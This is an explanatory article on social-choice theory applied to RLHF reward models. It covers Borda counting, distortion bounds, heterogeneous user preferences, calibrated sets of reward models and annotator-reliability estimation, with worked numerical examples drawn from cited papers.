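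The proof starts from the point where log loss is lowest. There, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. For each option, this requires the fitted chances of winning to match the actual results in total:

sum of fitted win chances against all opponents = sum of actual win shares against all opponents

Now suppose that each option also meets itself and wins half the time. This adds 1/2 to both sides. Dividing by the number of options turns the right side into the Borda count, with the comparison against itself included. The left side becomes a function of the option's own score s:

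f(s) = average, over all options, of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − that option's score)))

This function is the same for every option and increases with s, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching condition back to Zermelo.

In an earlier example, B came first by Borda count, although most voters preferred A to both B and C. If a developer tries to clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, A comes first instead because it beats both opponents. According to the survey, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many opponents they beat by majority.

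Borda counting favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants answer A to win can vote against A's closest rival in every comparison, even against answers they think are worse.

The theorem assumes that each score can be set freely, but a real reward model calculates all scores from the same parameters, so improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

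### The same votes, different benefits

A Borda count is an average of win chances, which can differ from the average benefit to users. The table shows two imaginary crowds choosing between answers A and B.

| Crowd | Preferences | Votes for A | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement | Everyone favours A by 0.475 logits | 62% | A by 0.475 |
| Strong division | 70% favour A by 2, 30% favour B by 10 | 62% | B by 1.6 |

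In the divided crowd, the 70% pick A 88% of the time and the rest almost never do, so A gets 0.7 × 0.88, or about 62%, of the votes. But the average preference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, which favours B. If each person votes once, no number of votes can distinguish the two crowds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only pooled comparisons can always rank options by average utility, meaning how much an option is worth to people on average.

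Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, slightly annoying. The other 20% need it to see how they could afford college. If the annoyance lowers a user's benefit by 0.1 units and the information raises it by 2, mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning them, so the reward model learns to penalise it.

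A preference in logits measures how consistently a person chooses, not necessarily how much they benefit. Someone might choose British spelling every time and gain very little. Treating average logits as average benefit assumes a logit represents the same benefit for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the ranking by average utility isn't automatically the better one.

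### Short, medium and long summaries

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the fitted reward is highest for a compromise that nobody strongly wants. Three equally large groups of readers judge summaries of three lengths. The table shows each length's value to each group, in logits.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
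| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins 5% of votes against the long one in the first group and 73% in each of the other groups, an average of 50.3%. It does equally well against the short one, so it has the highest Borda count even though its average value is the lowest.

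The example proves that the two rules can disagree, but the reward model in it scores medium summaries only 0.013 logits, or about 2 Elo points, above long ones. It would take about 95,000 votes between medium and long summaries to reduce the 95% margin of error to the size of that lead. The order would reverse if the third group's preference for medium fell from 1 logit to below 0.95.

The more important error is that the reward model gives the three lengths nearly equal scores, although readers on average value the shortest or longest summary a third of a logit more than the medium one. Suppose RLHF multiplies the odds of each answer by e raised to ten times its score. The fitted scores would raise the odds of a medium summary relative to a long one by 14%, whereas scores equal to the average values would cut those odds by 96%.

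### When the choice of pairs decides the winner

The ranking can also depend on which answers voters see most often. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size judge three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 beats answer 1 with 50.2% of the votes. But answer 1 gets 57.5% of the votes against answer 3, while answer 2 gets 52.0%. When answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers shown, the direct comparison between answers 1 and 2 matters more, and answer 2 ranks first. At 4%, the results against answer 3 matter more, and answer 1 ranks first. Voters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change either ranking.

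The reason is the same as for Arena's scores before weighting. When no single set of scores fits every pair, as happens when people's tastes differ, the pairs with the most votes influence the fit most.

Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with realistic preferences. They used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated from the answers how much each political group valued each option. Changing how often the options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the appearances from some options to others was enough. Respondents had not compared the options in pairs, so these figures depend on the model that converts survey answers into values.

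Language models make the problem worse by writing many versions of the same answer. Ten rewordings of answer 3 would affect the ranking just as showing it ten times as often would. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. The correction depends on a measure of similarity, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

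### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst possible loss. They divide the highest average utility any choice could achieve by the average utility of the choice a method makes from votes. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone votes by a Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency β:

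P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (A's utility − B's utility)))

If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited voters. For Borda counting, and so for a reward model with freely set scores, the ratio can't exceed the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for Borda |
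|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

In the case behind the third column, β is 5, and 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 97.5% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. A wins 50% of votes against each of the others, because the small group's near-certain votes for A balance the large group's slight tendency to vote against it. The votes therefore give no reason to choose A, even though its average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of each other answer.

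The bound measures how much the formula flattens. It is the ratio of the formula's slope for very weak preferences to its average slope up to the strongest preference. When β is small, its curve is nearly straight and little is lost.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, like the lottery over language models described earlier. It wouldn't help in the summary example, because the medium length narrowly beats both others, so the method would always choose it. The strongest preference in that example is 4 logits, which corresponds to a β of 4 and a guarantee of 2.1, while the actual ratio is 1.33.

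RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far training may move the language model from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose most votes compare answers A and B with a third answer that the language model almost never writes. The fitted scores mainly reflect those votes and may put A and B in the wrong order. Training can't shift the language model to the third answer, so the choice between A and B depends on those scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst ratio then grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

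The paper applies the results to Arena, where the first-place model could in principle give users much less benefit on average than a lower-ranked one. According to the paper, the loss could be unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs, and Arena shows new and leading models more often. But Arena weights its votes to imitate equal sampling of pairs. This should prevent the unlimited loss, but the ordinary loss from Borda counting remains.

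All these ratios describe the worst case, and no measurement of β shows how close real votes come to it. The ratios also depend on what counts as zero benefit. If every answer gave everyone an extra 0.5 units, nobody would vote differently, but the ratio of 2.5 in the example would fall to 1.03.

### The case for pooling

Pooled votes often give nearly the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and equally spread for each one. The summary example breaks this condition because everyone agrees on the value of a medium summary but not of the others. Pooling is therefore riskiest when some answers divide people much more than others.

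Even when users' tastes differ strongly, a reward model trained on their pooled votes may still predict their average preference fairly well. Shirali and colleagues relabelled pairs of chatbot answers using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the pooled, anonymous labels matched the users' average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a method with access to how each type would vote.

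One language model may also have to serve everyone, because the developer doesn't know who is asking or wants the same standards of truth and safety for all users. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is then the natural target. Votes reveal only the differences between a person's scores, so adding 5 to all of one person's scores changes neither their votes nor which answer has the highest average. But it can change which person appears worst off, so a rule that helps the worst-off person would depend on information that the votes don't contain.

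If a chatbot has some information about its users, pooling votes within groups can be enough. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one vote per person and gives a separate guarantee for each of several groups, which may overlap. When nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and training is free to choose it, the group's loss almost disappears, even if the members disagree about everything else.

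One test of this used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person. With Nash learning for the whole population, the worst-served group's best fixed choice would have given it 1.28 times the utility it received. With the group method, the ratio was 1.08. The group method requires knowing the groups in advance, and the groups have to be related to taste. For example, estimates from Arena suggest that 42% of voters prefer answers without tables, but a user's country or profession might not predict that preference.

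### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the model predicts an average and a standard deviation for each answer. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. An answer with a wide spread should have a win rate closer to 50% against every opponent, and the model can learn the spread from this pattern without knowing who voted.

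They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model wasn't given this information. It attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained only on helpfulness votes, 77% when trained only on harmlessness votes, and 53% when trained on both. The method therefore detected that the combined votes followed conflicting standards.

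A developer can avoid divisive answers by ranking answers on a low percentile of their score distributions. If the distributions are bell-shaped, an answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a first percentile of −3.7. An answer with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a first percentile of −0.4, so it ranks higher.

The researchers applied this rule to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best model that predicted a spread of scores did so 32% of the time using averages and 13% using the first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

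To work with ordinary votes, this method has to assume a form for the distributions. A wide spread can come from taste, noise or unclear instructions, and we can't tell which from the votes. Using the first percentile also gives a near-veto to any small group that strongly dislikes an answer, which may suit dangerous requests but would be a poor rule for jokes.

### Sets of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models whose rankings differ as often as people's do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues call a set of reward models calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

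A fairly small set of reward models is enough for a good approximation. If researchers could copy the tastes of k randomly chosen people into k reward models, the expected squared error in each share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points, whatever the population's size. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar result and show that leaving out extreme reward models reduces accuracy only slightly.

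A developer can train a separate language model with each reward model. The chatbot could then show several answers, let the user choose a version, or pick a version at random in proportion to its weight.

The method needs several annotators for each pair, because a single vote doesn't show what share of people prefer A, but it doesn't need to know who they are. It can't recover the real groups of annotators, because many different sets of reward models match the same vote shares. It can also represent noise as a difference of opinion. If every annotator has the same 62% chance of picking A, a calibrated set would still contain some reward models that always prefer A and others that always prefer B.

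### Two votes from the same person

Having each person vote twice can distinguish the two crowds that each gave A 62%. In the crowd with a mild shared preference, a person picks A twice in a row 0.62 × 0.62, or 38%, of the time. In the divided crowd, the figure is 0.7 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 54%. The excess over 38% shows how much the chance of picking A varies from person to person.

Shirali and colleagues use this variation to correct the average preference. For the divided crowd, their formula gives B a lead of about 1.8 logits, close to the true 1.6. But it is an approximation and can be much less accurate. In the first example of conflicting averages, where 60% favoured A by 2 and 40% favoured B by 4, it gives B a lead of 1.4 logits instead of the true 0.4. The formula correctly puts B ahead in both cases, whereas the pooled vote puts A ahead.

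The researchers also describe an exact method that collects one vote from every type of user on every pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. When people vote independently, the odds of everyone picking A versus everyone picking B are the product of their individual odds, so the log of those odds is the sum of their preferences, measured in log-odds.

In the summary example, the three groups prefer medium to long by −3, 1 and 1, which add up to −1. All three agree on medium 2.5% of the time and on long 6.9% of the time, which gives odds of e^(−1), matching that sum. Dividing the logit by three gives the true average of −1/3. But the method discards the 91% of pairs on which the groups disagree. For more than three groups, Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can use the discarded votes and still guarantee the right answer. Training a separate reward model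 for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding votes, but takes more computing.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two votes from each person can reveal the full distribution of tastes if those tastes depend on an answer's features in a simple enough way. Without such assumptions, the negative results described earlier still apply. The time a person takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they prefer their choice, and a website can record it without asking another question.

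### Estimating who is reliable

If the disagreement comes from careless annotators, a model can learn to give their votes less weight. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability between −1 and 1 for each annotator. An annotator with reliability 1 follows the shared scores, one with 0 chooses at random, and one with −1 tends to choose the opposite. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together, so it needs a record of which votes came from the same person and enough votes from each person.

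Allowing for annotators' reliability raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2% on 250,249 comparisons of which face looked older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% on 11,763 comparisons of how difficult texts were to read. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all annotators. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking then became much less accurate, while the ranking that allowed for reliability lost little accuracy.

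Both tasks have an answer to check against, such as a person's real age. The method could do harm if applied to taste. Suppose 70% of annotators like tables, 30% dislike them, and the answers they compare differ only in whether they use tables. The best fit gives the minority a negative reliability, so their votes against tables count as evidence in favour of tables.

### Leaving divided pairs unranked

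A ranking can leave a pair unranked unless, say, at least 70% of annotators agree on the winner. This requires several votes on each pair, and someone has to choose the threshold. A threshold on the pooled share would still treat the two 62% crowds alike. Leaving the pair unranked only for the divided crowd would require repeat votes from the same annotators, or group labels showing that the groups choose different winners.

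Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to benchmarks in which an AI judge compares chatbots. They found that such judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree. This penalises a chatbot that refuses a borderline request or asks what an unclear prompt means, although many annotators would have preferred that answer. They trained reward models on all the annotators' labels to predict a distribution of scores. These models were better than standard reward models at identifying the pairs on which annotators disagreed, with an AUC 0.16 higher (guessing scores 0.5). They then used this kind of prediction to find divisive prompts in an existing benchmark, so that its developers could remove them.

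Removing a prompt from a benchmark is easier than leaving it unresolved in a chatbot, because the chatbot has to give the user some response. When voters disagree about which answer is better, the chatbot could ask the user which kind they want.
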